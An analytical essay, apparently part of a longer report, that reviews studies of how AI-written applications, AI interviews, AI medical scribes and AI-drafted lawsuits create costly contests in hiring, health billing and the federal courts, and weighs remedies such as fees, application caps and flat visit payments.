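More applications would do less harm if employers could still use them to identify good workers. A tailored letter used to help partly because writing one took effort, and able workers found it easier. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) tested this on Freelancer.com, where people bid for short projects. They used a language model to score how well each proposal for a coding job fitted the advertisement. Before workers had AI, a score one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances as much as lowering the bid by $26, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. After AI spread, employers gave much less weight to how well a proposal fitted the advertisement, and the score no longer predicted whether the worker would complete the job.

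Galdin and Silbert then simulated the same market with no written signals. Workers in the top fifth by ability won 19 per cent fewer jobs, and those in the bottom fifth won 14 per cent more. Wages fell by 5 per cent. The combined gain to workers and employers fell by only 1 per cent, partly because nobody spent time on writing and the less able workers who won jobs tended to have lower costs. Removing the signals therefore mainly changed who got the work in the simulation. The simulation used data from before AI, so it does not show whom employers actually hired afterwards.

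In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) measured the effect of a tool that the same website gave subscribers to its more expensive plans in April 2023. The tool writes a proposal at one click. Using data on 5.8 million bids for about 114,000 jobs, they found that access to the tool made proposals more closely tailored. It may also have raised a worker's chance of hearing back from an employer by 5 per cent, though that result was not robust.

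Across the market, the correlation between tailoring and replies fell by 52 per cent. Employers turned to workers' reputation scores, whose correlation with replies rose by 22 per cent. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or completed jobs. These findings resemble the contest for a fixed prize. However, the data end five months after the launch, and relying on reputation may slowly do harm by shutting out newcomers. Reputation may also be a poor substitute for tailoring, since Galdin and Silbert estimated that visible characteristics such as reputation explain only about 3 per cent of the differences in ability.

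AI can make applications either less or more informative. Suppose an expert's letter scores 8 out of 10 and a beginner's scores 5. If AI adds 1 point to the expert's letter and 3 to the beginner's, the gap shrinks from 3 points to 1. But an expert writing in a second language might score only 5, against 4 for a beginner. If AI adds 4 points to the expert's letter by fixing the English, but only 1 to the letter of a beginner with little to say, the gap grows from 1 point to 4.

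In experiments reported in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026), job candidates and entrepreneurs wrote pitches with and without ChatGPT. On average, AI increased evaluators' errors about a candidate's expertise by 4 to 9 per cent, and their demand for costlier evidence, such as background checks, by 6 to 9 per cent. But AI made evaluators more accurate about candidates from countries where English is not the main language.

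### Interviews by AI

Employers can also use AI to gather information that written applications lack. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice of the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision. Applicants who spoke to the AI were 12 per cent more likely to receive an offer. According to an earlier abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025), 18 per cent more of them started work and 17 per cent more were still there after 30 days.

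Those percentages are based on all applicants. Starts and 30-day stays rose by about the same proportion, so recruits from the AI interviews were about as likely to stay as the others. The AI interviews seem to have helped recruiters find a larger number of suitable people, but not people who stayed longer. This is a real gain if the jobs would otherwise have stayed empty. If the firm had a fixed number of places, some of the extra offers may have replaced offers to applicants who spoke to a human. Recruiters also took about twice as long to review the AI interviews, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, so the firm saved less time than one might expect.

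Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, tested how useful the information from AI interviews is. In their first experiment, 1,108 applicants for four technical positions completed a 30- to 40-minute AI interview. Some recruiters saw a report on the interview, and others saw only the CV and a computer's score of it. Each recruiter drew up a shortlist, and a hiring manager then interviewed the shortlisted candidates without knowing which recruiter had chosen them. The manager passed 46 per cent of those chosen with the report and 29 per cent of those chosen without it.

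A second experiment, with 34,493 applications, found a gap of 20 percentage points. Both estimates are imprecise, as the 95 per cent range runs from about 1 to 34 points for the first and includes zero for the second. Two of the researchers work for micro1, which makes the interviewing system. Still, the likely mechanism makes sense, because about a fifth of those who completed the interview in the second experiment had listed a required skill in which the AI found no proficiency.

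The interviews shift much of the burden to applicants. The 1,108 people in the first experiment spent a total of roughly 550 to 740 hours on them. An employer whose own staff conduct interviews has a reason to invite only promising candidates, but an AI interviewer costs little, so the employer can invite everyone. Three-quarters of those invited did not finish.

If the people who drop out are mostly not serious about the job, the employer loses little. Aka and colleagues found some support for this, since people who completed the interview were more likely to report a new job five months later, even if they had failed it. But they also describe an experiment from *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) in which a recorded interview assessed by AI reduced the number of applicants who continued by about 53 per cent and deterred women and the best-qualified applicants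 most. An employer that measures only the quality of its shortlist will not notice the good candidates who left.

### Medical bills

In the early 1970s, American hospitals and doctors' offices installed computers to produce bills. Attewell writes that these computers issued so many duplicate bills that insurers' clerks struggled to avoid paying twice for the same treatment. Partly for this reason, insurers bought mainframes to check claims. Employers who paid for group insurance then asked for detailed breakdowns of the spending, and insurers whose computers could not produce them lost clients. Checking for duplicates mostly protected insurers from a problem that the hospitals' and doctors' computers had created. The breakdowns may have been worth their cost if employers used them to buy better insurance.

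Today the contest is over how much a provider can charge for each patient. Many American doctors receive more for a complex visit than for a simple one, and their notes have to justify the higher charge. An AI scribe is software that listens to an appointment and drafts the notes. Advisory Board (2026) describes three ways it can raise a doctor's income. Fuller notes may support a higher charge, the software may suggest billing codes the doctor would have left out, and the time saved may let the doctor see more patients. Seeing more patients provides more care, but higher charges and added codes may either correct earlier underbilling or simply move money from insurers and patients to providers.

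Suppose a clinic sees 100 patients a week and bills 60 simple visits at $100 and 40 complex ones at $150, which brings in $12,000. It buys an AI scribe, and the fuller notes let it bill ten of the simple visits as complex. The clinic now bills $12,500 for the same care. If the insurer responds by cutting both rates by 4 per cent, the clinic is back at $12,000, but a neighbouring clinic with the same mix of visits and no scribe falls to $11,520. The neighbour now has a reason to buy a scribe even if its doctors have no trouble with their notes.

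In April 2026 Axios reported that some insurers were already reducing payments or cracking down on coding practices. Insurers and providers in a working group run by the Peterson Health Technology Institute agreed that coding intensity had risen. Coding intensity refers to the number of codes per visit and how severe or complex they are.

The largest estimate of the cost comes from Blue Cross Blue Shield (BCBS), a federation of insurers. It linked $663 million of hospital inpatient spending to AI coding tools and at least $1.67 billion of outpatient spending to more aggressive coding, according to OPEN MINDS's *BCBS Analysis Finds AI-Driven Coding Linked To $663 Million*. The inpatient analysis covered plans with about 62 million members over the three years to March 2025, so the $663 million comes to about $11 a member. Insurers pay these bills, so they have an interest in a high estimate.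 Patients also pay, through premiums and the part of each bill that insurance does not cover.

More coding does not prove false coding. HLTH (2026) reports that one BCBS insurer audited a hospital system that recorded anaemia after childbirth unusually often, and found that fewer than 20 per cent of the cases met the clinical criteria. That is strong evidence about one hospital system, but the insurer chose it because its figures were extreme. The analytics firm Trilliant Health found more high-intensity codes at six health systems after they adopted ambient scribes. Healthcare Innovation's *What's the Link Between Ambient Scribes and Increased Coding Intensity?* notes that this could reflect more accurate records rather than deliberate overbilling.

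There is also evidence that scribes increase the amount of care doctors provide. A study at the University of California, San Francisco, found that doctors who used them saw 2.8 per cent more patients a week and brought in roughly $3,000 more a year. Insurers did not reject a larger share of their claims. The doctors had volunteered to use scribes early, so they may have differed from their colleagues in other ways, and the lead researcher said it was unclear how much of the gain came from extra care and how much from changed coding. Healthcare Brew reported that scribes had not led to more visits at Riverside, another health system.

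GAO's *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), a briefing from Congress's auditor, concludes that the effect on health spending is uncertain and that the tools' accuracy may be hard to verify. It cites a study in which AI scribes cut the time doctors spent on notes by 20 per cent, or two minutes an appointment. A doctor with 30 appointments a week would save an hour. That hour is a real gain unless the doctor spends it correcting the software or arguing with insurers.

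Insurers can also use AI to review and reject claims. Rejecting a claim saves the insurer money whether or not the claim was valid, so a high number of rejections does not show that the software is finding errors. Better measures are how often the insurer pays after an appeal and how many hours doctors and patients spend on appeals. To check the providers' side, clinicians could grade recordings of a random sample of appointments without seeing the bills. If their grades match the higher charges, the old records were incomplete, but if they match the old charges, the scribes have mainly transferred money to providers.

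### Lawsuits

Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, studied more than 4.5 million civil cases in American federal courts, excluding those brought by prisoners. Cases in which someone had no lawyer averaged about 23,000 a year from 2005 to 2022 and reached 41,490 in the 2025 fiscal year, rising from around 11 to 16.8 per cent of all cases. By May 2026, another 29,323 had been filed that year, according to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026).

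AI is probably a major cause of the growth in cases without lawyers. Shah and Levy ran 1,600 complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, through a program that detects AI-written text. The sample included complaints by lawyers. The program flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022 and 18 per cent of those from early 2026. The growth was also concentrated in disputes that rely on fairly standard documents, such as consumer credit, and there was hardly any in complex fields such as patents.

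Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, used prisoners' petitions as a comparison group in 89 federal districts. By 2025, self-representation had risen 6.6 percentage points more among everyone else than among prisoners, or 5.7 points more after allowing for an earlier trend. If prisoners have less access to AI, this gap makes a general change in the courts a less likely explanation for the rise. All three work for micro1, which also publishes tests of legal AI, but their court figures do not depend on those tests.

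They also explain who the new litigants might be. Someone with a legal claim will go to court alone if two conditions hold:

*chance of winning alone × value of the claim ≥ cost of drafting the documents*

*cost of a lawyer − cost of drafting ≥ (chance with a lawyer − chance alone) × value of the claim*

Suppose a lawyer costs $10,000 and wins half the time, while a person without a lawyer wins one time in ten and spends $1,500 worth of effort on the documents. People then represent themselves if their claim is worth between $15,000 and $21,250. Below that range they give up, and above it they hire a lawyer. If AI lowers the cost of drafting to $500, the range widens to between $5,000 and $23,750. Most of the people who newly represent themselves would otherwise have dropped their claims, and only those with claims above $21,250 would have hired a lawyer.

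The court records fit this pattern, since the number of cases with lawyers has barely changed. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found that new cases by plaintiffs without lawyers rose from an average of 4,152 a quarter before ChatGPT's release to 6,423 after it, while cases by plaintiffs with lawyers fell by 3 per cent.

It is less clear whether the newcomers gain from going to court. Cohen-Sasson examined complaints in civil rights and some other cases based on federal statutes. Courts dismissed 61.1 per cent of the complaints that showed signs of AI writing, compared with 53.6 per cent of the rest. The complaints with signs of AI writing cited more legal authorities but were no more likely to win. They also came more often from people with no earlier case in the sample, which suggests that AI was not just helping habitual litigants to sue more.

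Shah and Levy found little change in the overall pattern of outcomes. This is compatible with Cohen-Sasson's result, because only about 14 per cent of the freely drafted complaints in that sample showed signs of AI beyond the pre-ChatGPT level. If these were 7.5 percentage points more likely to be dismissed, the overall dismissal rate would rise by about one point.

A stable success rate across many more cases means that more people succeed. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, settlements rose from roughly 390 a quarter to more than 900. Some of these settlements probably compensated people who had been wronged and could not afford a lawyer. Others may have been payments by defendants who found it cheaper to settle than to fight a weak claim. The records do not show how many were of each kind, so they are not enough to determine whether AI has improved access to justice.

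Defendants and courts bear much of the burden. Strom (2026) reports in *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* that employment lawsuits by people without lawyers rose by 49 per cent in a year. Shah and Levy counted docket entries, which record each motion, response, order and hearing. By mid-2025 the average self-represented case produced 23.3 entries in its first 180 days, up from 16.9. Because the number of cases also grew, the total per court rose by 158 per cent.

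Cases took no longer to finish, so the courts seem to have absorbed the extra work so far. Entries also rose in cases where both sides had lawyers, from 18.2 to 22.5. Shah and Levy interpret this as both sides using a cheaper tool at the same time rather than as an arms race, which they present only as a possible future. To detect an arms race, researchers would need to check whether a long filing by one side causes the other to write a longer reply.

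### Manuscripts and grant proposals

Editors have a similar problem with submissions. Shah and Levy give the example of Clarkesworld, a science fiction magazine that temporarily stopped accepting stories in February 2023 after receiving five times the usual number. Unlike a magazine, which can pause submissions or hire more editors, federal courts cannot turn away all new cases, and only Congress can create more judgeships.

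Research journals and funding bodies also depend on a limited number of expert readers. A funding body with a fixed budget supports no more research if every applicant uses AI to polish a proposal, so the polishing is worthwhile only if it helps reviewers choose better projects. Papers are different because a sound new result can be useful even if it competes with others for journal space. The number of submissions therefore measures reviewers' workload rather than gains to science. A journal could learn more by checking whether the results it accepts hold up as often as before.

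### Comparing the three contests

| | Hiring | Medical billing | Courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize | A job | Payment for treatment | A judgment or settlement |
| Who spends | Applicants and employers | Providers and insurers | Both parties and the court |
| Is the prize fixed? | Mostly, since more letters do not create more jobs | No, because higher bills can raise premiums | Within one case, but AI also brings new claims to court |
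| Do the efforts cancel out? | Largely for written applications | Partly, if insurers cut rates in response | Unclear, since both sides file more but outcomes have hardly changed |
| Would the rivals accept a limit? | Probably, if it covered everyone | Insurers would, but providers with scribes might not | Defendants might, but people who could not otherwise sue would not |
| Does anyone else gain? | Employers, from better interviews | Patients, if doctors have more time for them | Perhaps future victims, if lawsuits deter wrongdoing |

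Written job applications come closest to a pure arms race. AI in medical billing transfers more money, but it may also bring the clearest benefit by saving doctors time. The courts are the hardest to judge, because a large increase in lawsuits would be welcome if the old costs of suing had kept out people with good claims.

### What can slow the escalation

Fees make each extra document costly again. In the lawsuit example, a filing fee of $1,000 would raise the smallest claim worth bringing alone from $5,000 back to $15,000. But it would keep out a tenant with a sound claim for $900. The number of self-represented cases nearly doubled despite the actual federal fee of $405, although courts can waive it for people who cannot afford it.

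Judges have instead tried to penalise misuse. Some have issued standing orders warning of penalties for misusing AI, according to ArentFox Schiff's *AI-Powered Pro Se Litigation Is Flooding Federal Courts*, and others have warned or punished plaintiffs who cited invented precedents. Such penalties target false documents without excluding honest litigants, but someone still has to read each one to find errors. Interim guidance bars federal judges from using AI to draft opinions. Shah and Levy suggest relaxing that rule, or sending simple cases to magistrate judges or through other faster procedures.

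A cap on applications, unlike a fee, makes each one use up a chance to apply elsewhere. If people can apply for only six jobs a month, their choice of employer shows some interest in the job. Freelancer.com allows six bids a month for free, 50 for $4.99 and 100 for $8.95, yet the average job in Cui and colleagues' data attracted about 51 bids. Selling extra bids weakens the cap and favours people who can pay. OpenAI limits applicants to five applications in six months, according to Particle.news' *AI Is Remaking Hiring as Mass Applications Surge*. A single employer's cap reduces the number of applications it has to read, but does not stop the same people from applying to hundreds of other firms. None of the studies of Freelancer.com varied the caps, so the effect of caps on the quality of hiring is unknown.

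Employers can also rely on evidence that is harder to fake, such as verified qualifications, supervised tests and records of past work. The measured results are more encouraging here, since shortlists based on AI interviews did better with hiring managers. But applicants can also use AI to train for interviews, and an employer that relies on reputation or referrals may overlook newcomers. A short paid trial would give newcomers a chance but would cost the employer more than reading a letter.

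Medical insurers could pay the same amount for every visit. At $120 a visit, both clinics in the earlier example would receive $12,000 for 100 patients, and extra codes would earn them nothing. A scribe would then be worth buying only if it saved doctors' time, improved care or let them see more patients. But a clinic would lose money on patients with complicated illnesses and might avoid them. The insurer would therefore have to pay more for sicker patients, and judge how sick they were from evidence that a clinic cannot change by writing longer notes.
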